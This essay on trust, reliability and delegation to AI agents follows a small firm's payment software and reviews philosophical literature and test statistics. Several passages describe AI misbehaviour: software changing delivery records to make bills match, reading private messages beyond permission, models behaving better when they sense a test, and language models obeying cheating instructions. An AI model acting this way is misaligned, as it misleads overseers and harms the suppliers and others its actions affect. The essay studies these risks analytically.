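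The idea of a stand-in works well for the supplier's software, because an institution answers for what it writes. But Ana is then trusting the supplier, and the software is only the supplier's means of dealing with her. The idea is less helpful for the software in her own office. If that software fails to pay an invoice, she can't hold this against the accounts department, because she is the only person in it.

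Tavani (2015) argues in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* that people can have trust relationships with artificial agents at four levels. These correspond loosely to Moor's four kinds of ethical agent, which range from machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences to full ethical agents. The levels reflect how autonomous the agent is, how much the person risks, and whether the two interact directly. Ana gives the software instructions and reads its messages, whereas a supplier may depend on it to get paid without knowing that it exists. These differences matter to anyone who delegates, but they don't show that the relationship is one of trust, because reliance can also vary in degree and in how much is at risk.

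### Between persons and objects

Donati thinks it is a mistake to regard artificial agents as either moral agents or mere objects. A failed thermostat leaves the house cold, whereas a driverless car might have to choose between protecting its passengers and protecting a pedestrian, and its users count on it to choose acceptably. She therefore suggests that trust lies on a spectrum, with artificial agents somewhere between people and objects such as bookshelves.

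The seriousness of the harm can't explain why artificial agents have this position, since a collapsing bridge may kill more people than a car. Donati considers a similar objection about landmines and replies that a landmine, unlike an autonomous weapon, doesn't assess the situation before it explodes. This suggests that the agent's discretion is what matters. Before Ana gives the software discretion over payments, she should find out not only how often it makes mistakes but also, for example, whether it keeps small suppliers waiting so that it can pay large ones first. But she would want to know the same about a written payment policy, which nobody thinks is partly a person.

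Zanotti and colleagues avoid the spectrum by distinguishing two notions of trust. Both require reliability and something else that gives the trustor some assurance when she is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. With people, this may be their motives or moral obligations. With AI systems, it consists of properties such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

One example is software that detects skin cancer. It may do as well as doctors in tests but much worse with dark-skinned patients, because its training data included too few of them. This is partly a failure of reliability, if the software's job is to detect cancer in every patient. Other requirements go beyond accuracy. For example, a patient may reasonably want to know how the system reached even a correct diagnosis.

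Zanotti and colleagues distinguish two notions of trust with a common core. They say this answers the objection that they have stretched the word "trust" too far, because they haven't stretched either notion. They would not introduce separate notions for lifts and thermostats, because AI systems are more autonomous and harder to understand than those devices, and people increasingly let AI systems make important decisions. They also mention that talk of trustworthy AI could instead be treated as a metaphor.

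Separating two notions of trust removes most of the disagreement with the sceptics. Ryan can be right that people shouldn't trust AI the way they trust one another, and Zanotti and colleagues can be right that AI systems should be fair and transparent as well as accurate. They still disagree about whether to call both notions "trust".

### "Trustworthy AI" and who is answerable

The European guidelines apply the word "trustworthy" to the technology, to the people and organisations behind it, and to the wider systems in which people use it. Ryan objects mainly to calling the technology trustworthy. He thinks this encourages people to see AI as human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. Viehoff cites the philosopher Pepijn Al's similar worry that developers may seem to share responsibility with the system or to have none at all. Ryan recommends speaking of "reliable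 AI" instead.

Some critics use weaker arguments. Donati quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who holds that nobody can trust AI because trust is a relationship between peers. But infants trust their mothers, who are not their peers.

The worry about responsibility is more serious. Suppose Ana's software sends 6,000 euros to a thief, and the director tells the board, "We trusted the AI and it let us down." He has left out the vendor, who never tested the software with forged letters, and himself, since he told Ana to stop checking the payments.

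In reply, Viehoff cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman as evidence that people who assess the trustworthiness of AI agents are no more likely to hold the agents fully responsible. The guidelines also require accountability and human oversight, so a system for which nobody is accountable doesn't meet their standard. And Zanotti and colleagues warn that if we expand "reliable" to include fairness and other values, moral questions may look like technical ones for designers to solve. That could also take responsibility away from people.

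Replacing "trust" with "rely on" would do little to solve the problem. The director could have said, "We relied on the AI and it failed," and still left out the vendor and himself. "Trustworthy" may be the more misleading word in an advertisement, because it suggests a character that the product doesn't have. But whichever word people use, they need to say who will answer for a failure.

### What matters to someone who delegates

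Much of this dispute does not affect Ana's decision. Whether she calls her attitude trust or reliance, the software is equally likely to pay the suppliers correctly, a mistake costs the firm the same amount, and a check takes the same time. Ryan and Nguyen could agree on every fact about the software and still describe her attitude differently.

Some grounds of trust depend on whether the software has motives or commitments. If the software can't treat Ana's counting on it as a reason to pay, she can't trust it in Hieronymi's sense. If it can't make commitments, its assurances are at most evidence of what it will do, and she has to direct any complaint at a person or an organisation. She also can't expect it to work harder because it wants her good opinion, as Emil might. She can test whether encouraging instructions improve its work, as she would test any other setting.

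Knowing a trustee's motives also helps a trustor predict what the trustee will do in new situations. Ben's honesty about the overpayment gives Ana some reason to think he would refuse a bribe, although nobody has ever offered him one. She doesn't know whether anything in the software works like honesty, so she needs other evidence of how it would handle a forged letter before she lets it act on one announcing a new account.

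## What evidence can justify relying on an AI agent

One piece of evidence about Ben often supported several conclusions. Reporting the overpayment showed that he was honest and that he read the figures carefully. Evidence about software tends to be narrower. A test may show that the software can match invoices to orders, but not whether it will use only the accounts and files Ana intended.

### Competence and alignment

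Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, treat these as separate conditions of justified trust. An assistant is competent if it has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do. It is aligned if what it does fits its users' values and interests. The same two questions arise about the developer, who needs the skill to build a capable assistant and also the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. For Ana, this gives four things to find out:

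| | The software | Its vendor |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Can it tell that a bill for twelve desks doesn't match a delivery of ten? | Does the vendor know how to test software that makes payments? |
| **Alignment** | Does it use only the files and accounts she opened to it? | Does the vendor earn more if the software pays through a particular bank? |

Alignment in this sense doesn't require the software to care about anyone. Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems lack the motives and commitments of a moral agent, so Ana can look for evidence of alignment without first deciding whether software has a mind.

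Manzini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access to her. The flights are real and the rooms are clean, so testing whether the bookings go through would not reveal the problem. In another example, a medical assistant gives convincing but unsafe advice after its developers train it further on forum posts by people without medical training discussing their illnesses. Manzini and colleagues count this as accidental misalignment, though one could as easily call it incompetence. The label matters less than the fact that a single test seldom covers both misalignment and incompetence.

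Evidence of competence can even justify more caution. Chen cites the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who thought that if we trust someone's competence but not her intentions, we would probably say we distrust her. If Ben were stealing, his bookkeeping skill would help him hide it.

Ana's impressions of the software are poor evidence on either point. According to research that Manzini and colleagues review, people tend to see more autonomous systems as more competent, and human-like behaviour can lead people to trust a system despite its low reliability.

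### Good results from a process nobody can follow

Ana can't check the software's competence by following its calculations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who doesn't know every element of it that bears on whether its result is right. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper on computer simulations, Durán and Formanek point out that many processes are opaque to everyone, because nobody has the time or memory to go through all the steps. If we had to go through them before believing a result, we could never justifiably believe such a simulation's results.

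One response is to make the process less opaque. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes a technique that estimates how much each input influenced a program's result. In its example, a program classed a 23-year-old man as having a low income, although he had 14,000 dollars in capital gains. The report on his case attributed the classification mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his country of origin, as one might have suspected. Such a report is useful, but it comes from another program, which may be mistaken or may serve the interests of the bank that runs it. Checking it with a third program raises the same worry. Ana has a similar problem if she asks the software why it paid a bill, because its explanation is another output she has to assess.

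The other response accepts that the process is opaque and asks how well it performs. It comes from reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's comparison is with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck. Durán and Formanek apply this to computers under the name "computational reliabilism". On their view, a researcher may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and four sources can support the claim that it is:

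- methods for verifying that the program computes what it should and validating it against the world
- tests of whether its results survive changes in its assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the knowledge of experts

Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied it to medicine, arguing that an opaque system's reliability gives doctors a reason to trust its outcomes.

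This is roughly how Ana treats Ben, since she can't follow what goes on in his head either. But Goldman's theory allows a belief to be justified even if the believer knows nothing about the process that produced it. Suppose Ana chose her software after reading a careful independent test, and Carla chose the same product by tossing a coin. If the product is reliable, both women's beliefs about which suppliers have been paid come from a reliable process. But only Ana had a reason to rely on it, so reliability alone doesn't justify trust.

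Durán and Formanek see this problem and also require researchers to have reasons to think that their methods for establishing reliability are reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may use a random-number generator to set its starting positions, and if the numbers aren't really random, nobody should trust the results. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

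Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, welcome the requirement but think the theory attributes reliability to the wrong thing. People form beliefs from what a computer shows them, so the relevant process includes the person. Suppose a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. In Ana's office, the software might mark a letter "verified" when it has checked only that the letterhead matches an earlier one. A user who knows this won't conclude that the bank account is genuine.

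Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, applies reliabilism to the belief that matters most for delegation, that the system is trustworthy. He thinks this belief comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. A credence of 0.9 is "vindicated" if the objective probability that the system is trustworthy is also 0.9. He interprets that probability as the chance that a system of this kind still works to the standard its designers set. A credence is justified if it comes from a method of assessing systems that tends to produce credences close to the objective probabilities.

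Suppose Ana reads in a brochure that nine in ten customers renew their contracts, and therefore adopts a credence of 0.9. If the objective probability happens to be 0.9, her credence is vindicated but not justified, because customers renew for many reasons and the same method would mislead her about other products.

Ferrario concedes that the objective probabilities are generally unknown and that introducing them is mainly useful for theory, so Ana can't check her credence against them. Instead, she can look at how well a method of assessment has performed before. If an auditor certified a hundred payment systems and only one later fell below its standard, she has a reason to let the auditor's next certificate affect her credence.

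### How many clean runs Ana needs

Durán and Pozzi call an algorithm reliable if it gives outputs of scientific value "more often than not". This standard is far too weak for Ana, and they raise a related objection themselves. A system that usually diagnoses cancer correctly still counts as reliable after it tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy, because the standard considers only how often the system is right and ignores how much harm each mistake does.

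Coleman's rule puts the cost back in. Suppose the firm is buying machinery again, so Ana gains 40 euros in a month when the software pays everything correctly and loses 6,000 euros in a month when it doesn't. The required chance of success is

p > 6,000/6,040 = 150/151, or about 0.9934.

Because a single bad month cancels the gains of 150 good ones, the software's failure rate must be below 1/151, or about 0.66 per cent.

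Ana can't observe this rate directly. She can only run the software many times and count the failures. Suppose she sees none in n runs. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1/151 would produce such a record with probability (150/151)ⁿ, and worse software would do so less often. If she wants that probability to be at most 5 per cent, she needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(150/151) ≈ 450.9,

which means 451 runs without a failure. Statisticians would say that she can then rule out a failure rate of 1/151 or more at 95 per cent confidence. This is not the same as a 95 per cent probability that the software is good enough, which also depends on what she had reason to think before the test.

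The table gives the corresponding figures for other cases. A check again costs 15 euros and catches 80 per cent of failures.

| Loss from a failure (euros) | Ana checks the list | Failure rate must be below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Yes | 15.6% | 18 |
| 600 | No | 6.25% | 47 |
| 6,000 | Yes | 2.0% | 148 |
| 6,000 | No | 0.66% | 451 |

Ben's 48 clean months are just enough for him to pay ordinary invoices unchecked, but far too few for the machinery. The software would need 451 runs, far more than Ana's records could provide. Each run is a month of sixty invoices, so 451 runs would take more than 37 years of ordinary work. Ana or the vendor would have to build test months instead, with about 27,000 invoices in all.

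Good software can also fail the test. If the true failure rate were 0.2 per cent, less than a third of the limit, the software would have only a 41 per cent chance of completing 451 runs without a failure. If it failed once, Ana could extend the test, but she would need about 715 runs in total, with no second failure, to reach the same confidence.

She could reasonably ask why she needs 95 per cent confidence. If she were simply making the best bet, she could stop after only 150 clean runs, because Laplace's rule of succession, which she used for Ben, would then put the chance of success above 150/151.

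Schmidt and Blatt discuss a driver who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and decides to deposit a cheque the next day. If being wrong would cost him a small fine, we may say he knows that the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, we may think he doesn't know this until he has checked the opening hours, although his evidence is the same. Some philosophers infer that the stakes affect what counts as knowledge, and others reject this. If the inference is right, higher stakes should require both a higher success rate from an AI agent and better reasons to believe it has that rate.

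Ana should not count the stakes twice, since the possible loss of 6,000 euros already raised the required success rate from 0.9375 to 0.9934. But Laplace's rule adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the software's record, and nothing about the software justifies them. With 6,000 euros at risk, a small error in the estimated rate can turn an expected gain into an expected loss, so Ana has good reason to ask for more than 150 runs, though 95 per cent is not the only sensible figure.

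### What the number assumes

The calculation is valid only if:

- the test runs are a fair sample of the work the software will do
- Ana counts as failures everything that she would regard as a failure
- the software behaves the same way when nobody is testing it
- neither the software nor its surroundings change afterwards
- the runs are independent, so that each one adds new information

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues that AI systems are often reliable over a limited range of inputs and unreliable outside it. He cites an experiment in which a vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97 per cent of all possible poses wrong, labelling an overturned fire truck a bobsled, for example. Buijsman concludes that we should measure reliability over inputs similar to the actual one, and only for the kind of belief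 in question.

By that standard, Ana shouldn't use one figure for everything in the accounts inbox. Suppose her 451 test months include three forged letters and the software catches all three. At 95 per cent confidence, this shows only that it catches more than about 37 per cent of forgeries. Forgeries may also become more common than they were in her test once thieves learn that software is paying the bills.

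The length of a task matters as much as its type. Manzini and colleagues point out that an assistant carrying out a long series of actions on its own may cause an accident if there is even one it can't perform safely.

Suppose the software has a 0.9999 chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent. If each of the sixty invoices takes one step, the software will fail in about 0.6 per cent of months, which is just within the limit for machinery. If each takes ten steps, because the firm pays for machines in instalments and someone has to check contracts and delivery notes, it will fail in about 5.8 per cent. Ana could therefore learn little about the machinery payments from a test on simple invoices.

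**Counting the right failures.** A test result also depends on what the tester counts as success. An AI system may meet its stated goal in a way that nobody intended, which AI safety researchers call "specification gaming". Suppose the software's goal is to make every bill match a delivery, and in 20 of the 451 test months it does so by changing a delivery record from ten desks to twelve. Ana will find no failures if she checks only whether bills and deliveries match, but if she counts those 20 months as failures, the failure rate is about 4.4 per cent, almost seven times the limit for machinery.

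A scorer may also overlook a failure because it doesn't affect the result. Suppose the software can't find an order, so it searches Ben's private messages, which Ana never gave it permission to read, finds the order there and pays the right amount. If Ana scores only payments, she has tested the software's competence but learned almost nothing about whether it stays within her instructions.

Professional testing can have a similar gap. Manzini and colleagues observed in 2024 that safety evaluations focused on AI systems' capabilities and technical components, and neglected the harm that arises when people use the systems.

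Test results can justify relying on an AI agent only if it behaves similarly outside tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that signs of a model being aware it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent of cases over one experimental training run. Such awareness doesn't prove that a model acts differently in tests, and one training run can't establish how common the change is. But if a model does behave better when it detects a test, it will fail less often in tests than at work. Running more of the same tests won't correct this, because each one has the same bias.

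People also behave differently when they are being checked. Ben may be more careful in the week when the auditors visit. Ana has less to worry about with him, because she has also seen his ordinary work and the auditors examined books he had closed long before they arrived.

Even a fair test goes out of date if the system or its surroundings later change. Ferrario therefore treats trustworthiness as something a system has at a particular time. The surroundings can change while the program stays the same. Buijsman gives the example of software that predicted demand for products well until the pandemic, when people suddenly bought large quantities of hand gel and face masks. The vendor may also replace the model that runs Ana's software without changing the product's name, in which case the 451 runs are evidence about a model she no longer uses.

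**Independent runs.** Suppose the vendor produced its 450 clean runs by replaying the same 45 months ten times each. If the software nearly always treats the same invoice the same way, Ana has little more than 45 independent runs. At 95 per cent confidence, those runs rule out only failure rates of about 6.4 per cent or more, which is almost ten times the limit for machinery.

### Why the outcomes were good

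These assumptions all concern the link between past and future success. In Buechner's example, Jill faces a simpler form of this problem, because Jack has a perfect record but she doesn't know what produced it.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose Ana considers two explanations for the software's good results:

- It is sound. It fails in 0.1 per cent of months, whether or not anyone is testing it. She thinks this is 95 per cent likely.
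- It performs well only in tests. It never fails in a test but fails in 10 per cent of months when it works alone. She thinks this is 5 per cent likely.

The software then passes all 451 test runs. If it is sound, the chance of such a record was 0.999^451, or about 0.64. If it performs well only in tests, the record was certain. So the probability of the bad explanation goes up, from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. Ana should now expect the software, when it works alone, to fail in

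0.924 × 0.1% + 0.076 × 10% ≈ 0.86%

of months. This is above the limit of 0.66 per cent, so she should not let it pay for machinery unchecked, even though it has passed the test with a perfect score.

The increase depends on the figures, and it would disappear if the sound software never failed either. But whatever the figures, passing these tests can't make the bad explanation less likely, because software of that kind always passes them. A record of good outcomes supports trust only when combined with an assumption about why the outcomes were good. In everyday cases, the assumption is so safe that we don't notice it. For example, we assume that an espresso machine works the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

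To support the assumption, Ana needs evidence that would be different if the assumption were false. She could audit a sample of the software's real work afterwards and compare its failure rate with the rate in tests. She could check which files it opened as well as which bills it paid. She could also vary things that shouldn't matter. If the software stops detecting wrong amounts when a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, it was relying on the layout. Testing whether results survive changes, Durán and Formanek's second source of reliability, is especially useful because it can reveal this kind of dependence.

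Partial knowledge of how the software works can also help, even if nobody can follow every step. Schmidt and Blatt doubt that computational reliabilism can do without transparency entirely, because an assessor needs some idea of where errors might come from. Durán and Pozzi raise a related concern, the "tyranny of the few", in which the few available signs of reliability may have too much influence on the verdict. A long list of correct payments is easy to produce and looks impressive, so Ana may rely on it too heavily when she lacks other evidence.

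Durán and Pozzi also argue that reliability is not enough to justify trust, even when the evidence for it is excellent. They describe a program that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. They think nobody should trust its outputs, and that a judge who sentenced someone because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights.

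This objection combines two complaints. One is that the program may not be detecting criminality. If the photographs of criminals differed from the others in lighting or expression, the program could score 95 per cent by detecting that difference. A reliabilist can accept this complaint, because the program would then be unreliable on new photographs.

The other complaint would remain even if the program were right about every face. Courts should punish people for what they have done, not for the shape of their noses. Similarly, Ana's software might hold back payments to every supplier from a country where invoice fraud is common. This might prevent enough fraud to save the firm money, but honest suppliers would have to wait for their money because of where they are based.

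Ana could respond by counting each such delay as a failure. Reliability would then include fairness to suppliers, and she could test for it. But she would first have to decide that fairness to suppliers is part of the job, which testing can't settle. The objection therefore shows that someone has to decide what the software should be reliable at, not that reliability is the wrong kind of evidence. This is why Manzini and colleagues are right to ask about alignment as well as competence.

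### Evidence that Ana can't gather herself

A small firm can't run 451 test months, disguise them as real work and repeat them all after each update. Ferrario similarly argues that users in general can't carry out thousands of security tests before each decision. He suggests they rely on certificates from auditors and regulators and on other users' assessments. Schmidt and Blatt think that most users need certifiers, and that developers should provide a "construction model". This lists the main parts of the system, how they interact, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them.

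Manzini and colleagues look for evidence in the design of the assistant, the practices of the organisation that develops it, and oversight by third parties. They warn that documents about such measures are only a signal of trustworthiness, not proof of it.

If Ana relies on a certificate, she also relies on the certifier's competence and alignment. If the vendor pays the certifier and can take its business elsewhere, she has a reason to discount a favourable result. She should also read what the certificate covers, because it is of little use to her if the certifier tested last year's version, included no forged letters, or recorded only whether the payments arrived.

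If Ana can't get a better certificate, she can give the software the machinery payments and read its list each month. That lowers the number of clean runs she needs from 451 to 148. But the lower figure holds only if her check catches 80 per cent of the software's failures, and a forged letter good enough to fool the software may fool her too.

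## Authority, responsibility and the limits of delegation

Suppose Ana finds a reliable certificate that the software's failure rate is below 0.66 per cent. She has good reason to rely on the software for the machinery payments, but she may still have no right to delegate them to it.

### Authority that Ana doesn't have

Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate a power unless whoever gave it permits this. Ana pays the firm's bills because the director gave her the job and the bank has her signature on file. If the director wanted someone he knows to approve the machinery payments, she may let the software prepare the list but not approve it, however rarely the software fails. She would also need the director's permission to let an excellent accountant he didn't know approve the payments.

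Ana also can't delegate powers she never had. If the software searches Ben's private messages for a missing order, it does something Ana could not have authorised, because she has no right to open his messages.

Sometimes the obstacle to delegating is a duty to someone else. Suppose the director has to dismiss one of two clerks, and a program predicts their future work better than he can. The clerk who loses his job might accept the prediction and still say the firm owed him a decision by a person who would hear him out and could change their mind.

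*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports that Norwegian patients were generally confident about the use of AI in their health service but wanted a second opinion from a professional, because they thought it easier to hold a person accountable than a machine. Their preference doesn't establish a right to that second opinion, and some patients might reasonably choose the machine if it is more accurate. But greater accuracy doesn't remove the patients' reason for wanting a professional involved, since someone still has to answer for the mistakes that remain.

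A director who has a duty to decide on dismissals himself does not fulfil it just by signing them. If he confirms every dismissal a program proposes without opening the file, he has not made the decision himself.

### Trusting people through a machine

Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, gives an account of who is answerable for delegated decisions. Suppose a doctor used to judge for herself which frail patients needed extra care to keep them from returning to hospital. Now a program marks each patient's risk with a colour, and she mostly goes by the colour. She has given the program discretion over which patients need extra care. Nickel's notion of discretion follows that of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who applied it to questions that no rule settles in advance.

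For Nickel, as in the compromise Viehoff considered, the doctor trusts the program if she is disposed to give it this discretion because she thinks it will and should answer well. A doctor who uses it only because she has no other good option doesn't trust it, and neither does one who thinks highly of it but gives it no authority. The second exclusion seems too strict, since Ana can trust Ben and still pay the invoices herself because the bank insists on her signature. The word "disposed" may cover her case, though, because she would give Ben the job if the bank allowed it.

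Nickel, like Simion and Kelp, holds that the program *should* answer well because that is its function. He adds that the program is "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation". The practitioners who design and deploy it bear that obligation, and they owe it to the doctor. By inviting doctors to trust the program, they commit themselves to making sure that it does its job without undercutting values such as fairness and patients' well-being. If they advertised it as reliable for a task and it isn't, the doctor may blame them.

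But the doctor has probably never met these people, and good practitioners can produce a bad program. Nickel suggests, without committing himself to the view, that she can trust the practitioners even if she doesn't know them, as she does the people who deliver her parcels. On this view, she can trust them through the program, much as a listener forms a view of an unknown composer through the music.

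Nickel also gives four questions for deciding whether such trust is sound:

1. Over what question does the doctor give the program discretion?
2. Are there good reasons for doing so, such as fewer errors or lower costs?
3. Does the doctor have access to those reasons?
4. Does the discretion have proper limits?

An accurate program can fail the last two. For example, if managers secretly use it to compare doctors' performance, a doctor who would object trusts the program without knowing what it is for.

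Fossa (2019), in *«I Don’t trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency*, reserves the word "trust" for people. In Fossa's view, users rely on an artificial agent directly, and through it they trust the people who design, make, sell and deploy it. This differs fairly little from the view of Nickel, who allows that trust in the program may reduce to trust in practitioners. But Nickel thinks the doctor also has a normative expectation of the program itself, which is more than reliance.

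*AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting its designers and users, and raises a concern about patients who have no choice but to trust programmers they will hardly ever meet.

De Laat (2016), in *Trusting the (ro)botic other*, describes how someone can trust a machine without knowing its makers. A patient who trusts a hospital may assume that it tested its robots before putting them into use. She then treats the robots as trustworthy because she is in what de Laat calls a "zone of trust". Strictly speaking, she is relying on the hospital's accountability.

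### When everyone did their part

These accounts are easy to apply when someone was careless. Suppose instead that the vendor tested Ana's software on thousands of forged letters and truthfully told its customers that about one in 2,000 gets through. The director read an independent audit before buying it, and Ana checked the payment list every month, as the vendor advised. A very good forgery still gets past both the software and Ana. A thief receives 6,000 euros meant for a small joinery, which then can't pay its staff that Friday.

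Nickel writes that practitioners must "ensure" that a program carries out its function, but also that they owe "due care". If the vendor had to ensure success, it broke its obligation even though it could hardly have done more. If it owed only due care, it met its obligation, and nobody is to blame for the failure of Ana's expectation. The second reading is more plausible because the vendor was open about the error rate. But it doesn't identify anyone the joinery can turn to, since Nickel's practitioners owe their obligation chiefly to the person who gave the program discretion, which the joinery did not do.

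In Fossa's terms, the software Ana relied on failed, but the people she trusted through it did not let her down. This describes her position well, though it doesn't help the joinery either.

De Laat's account does better here, because an institution can be accountable for a loss that none of its members carelessly caused. The firm still owes the joinery 6,000 euros, no matter who tricked it. But in other cases, an institution may use "accountability" to mean only that it will look into what happened. It also isn't always sensible to extend trust in an institution to its machines, since a hospital with excellent surgeons may be poor at testing software.

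The same letter might have fooled Ben, and he would not have been to blame either. But he could have explained on Monday what he saw and why he believed it, and apologised to the joinery. If the software made the payment, someone else has to explain and apologise. Unless the vendor, the director or Ana agreed beforehand to do so, each can truthfully say that they did their part.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI with older imagined servants, such as the Golem of Jewish legend, and locates moral responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". This is a good answer to anyone who blames the software, but it doesn't settle which of the three should ring the joinery. It would help to follow De Laat's suggestion that teams of people and robots make a human member responsible for managing outsiders' trust in the team.

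### Five conditions of legitimate delegation

Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that reliability is a property of a system, whereas legitimacy concerns the relation between a user and the agent that acts for her. Delegation is legitimate, in this sense, if it is compatible with the user's agency. Mateescu proposes five conditions, and software that always pays the right amount to the right account could fail any of them:

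| Condition | What Ana must be able to do | How accurate software could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Choose what to hand over, and take it back | An update turns on automatic payment without asking her |
| Bounded scope | Set limits on what the software does | It starts renegotiating suppliers' prices |
| Intelligible oversight | Find out what it did and why | Its log lists the payments but not its reasons for accepting a new bank account |
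| Contestability | Interrupt, revise or refuse | It pays by instant transfer, which she can't reverse |
| Preservation of practical capacities | Keep the skills she needs to supervise | After two years she can no longer spot a forged letter |

Even reliable software can act before anyone has a chance to contest its decision. The software fails in 0.1 per cent of months, well within the limit for machinery. When a new saw arrives and the delivery matches the order, the software pays the bill at once. A carpenter told Ana that morning that the saw shakes badly, and she would have held the payment until the supplier repaired it, but the software has already sent the money.

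The software did its job by any reasonable measure. Ana could add faulty machines to her list of reasons to hold a payment, but she can't list every reason in advance. Mateescu similarly argues that an agent may act consistently with its objectives and still produce a result its user would reject given the wider circumstances. A power to stop the payment covers the cases Ana didn't foresee.

The condition about practical capacities also affects the calculation of whether to delegate. Suppose a cheaper program fails in 1.5 per cent of months. Ana's check costs 15 euros and catches 80 per cent of failures, so with 6,000 euros at risk the firm can expect to gain

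0.985 × 40 − 0.015 × 0.2 × 6,000 − 15 = 6.40 euros a month.

If she gets out of practice and catches only 40 per cent, the firm can expect to lose 29.60 euros a month. The program hasn't changed, so testing it again would not reveal the problem.

This argument is weaker for software that doesn't need checking. Many people can no longer do long division because they use calculators, and few of them miss it. Mateescu accepts that delegation is often necessary and treats its long-term effects as an open question. The paper cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more tended to do worse on critical thinking. But the survey didn't cover delegation to agents, and a correlation doesn't show whether AI use caused the difference.

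A more serious gap is that all five conditions protect only the user. The thief who sent the forged letter could have used an agent and met every condition by authorising it, setting its limits, reading its logs, being able to stop it at any time and keeping his skills as a forger. Mateescu doesn't claim that the list is exhaustive, and it needs at least one more condition, to protect the people the agent acts on.

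### Delegates that don't refuse

Human delegates give those people some protection, because they sometimes refuse to do wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what happens without it in 13 experiments. In the main task, participants reported ten die rolls that only they could see and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. In the first study, 597 people either made the reports themselves or instructed a program in one of three ways:

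| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Made the reports personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results among them were much the same.

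Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily people can avoid admitting to themselves that they are lying. People who turn a dial toward profit can leave the method to the program, but they have to spell out the lie if they tell it to report every 2 as a 6. Some of the difference may come from the number of options, since the dial had seven settings and there were only three sets of example data. The main findings held, however, when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead.

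People therefore cheated more through machines than when they acted for themselves. It is less clear that they cheat more through machines than through other people. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both machine and human delegates. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not differ clearly between machines and people. In a version about tax, participants wanted mach
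 delegates to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average, and human delegates to declare 85.0 per cent.

When instructed to cheat fully, human delegates complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, although refusing cost them money. Four language models complied in about 60 per cent of cases in the tax version of the task and about 95 per cent in the dice version. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective remedy, and general reminders about honesty were less effective.

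The sums were tiny, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The difference in roles matters more. Suppose the director tells the payment software to keep as much cash in the bank as possible until the end of the year, and it pays every small supplier late. Ben might have refused, or asked whether the director really meant that.

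To the director, the software's obedience makes it more reliable. In a further experiment, participants chose delegates based on their past reports. They preferred dishonest ones and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A delegate's record can be excellent evidence that it will do what the principal wants and also a reason for everyone else to object to the delegation.

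### Orders that pass through several agents

Obedience does more damage when agents pass work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. It argues that current AI models comply with whatever their safety training and instructions don't clearly forbid, and it describes each agent in such a chain as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Suppose Ana tells one agent to clear the unmatched bills by Friday. The first agent tells a second to remove all the mismatches, and the second tells a third to correct any delivery record that disagrees with a bill. No single order sounds alarming, but the third agent falsifies the records.

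Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. They say a delegator, whether a person or a program, should match its trust to what the delegate can do. When an order is allowed but ambiguous in context, they want agents to stop and question it or ask a human.

An agent may be reluctant to object to an instruction because of what aviation researchers call an authority gradient, a gap in rank or experience so wide that a junior pilot doesn't speak up about a captain's mistake. AI agents tend to please whoever instructs them, which could have a similar effect. Yet the paper also recommends steeper gradients for actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade, where objections are most valuable. Perhaps there should be strict limits on who may order such an action, while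 every agent in the chain remains free to object.

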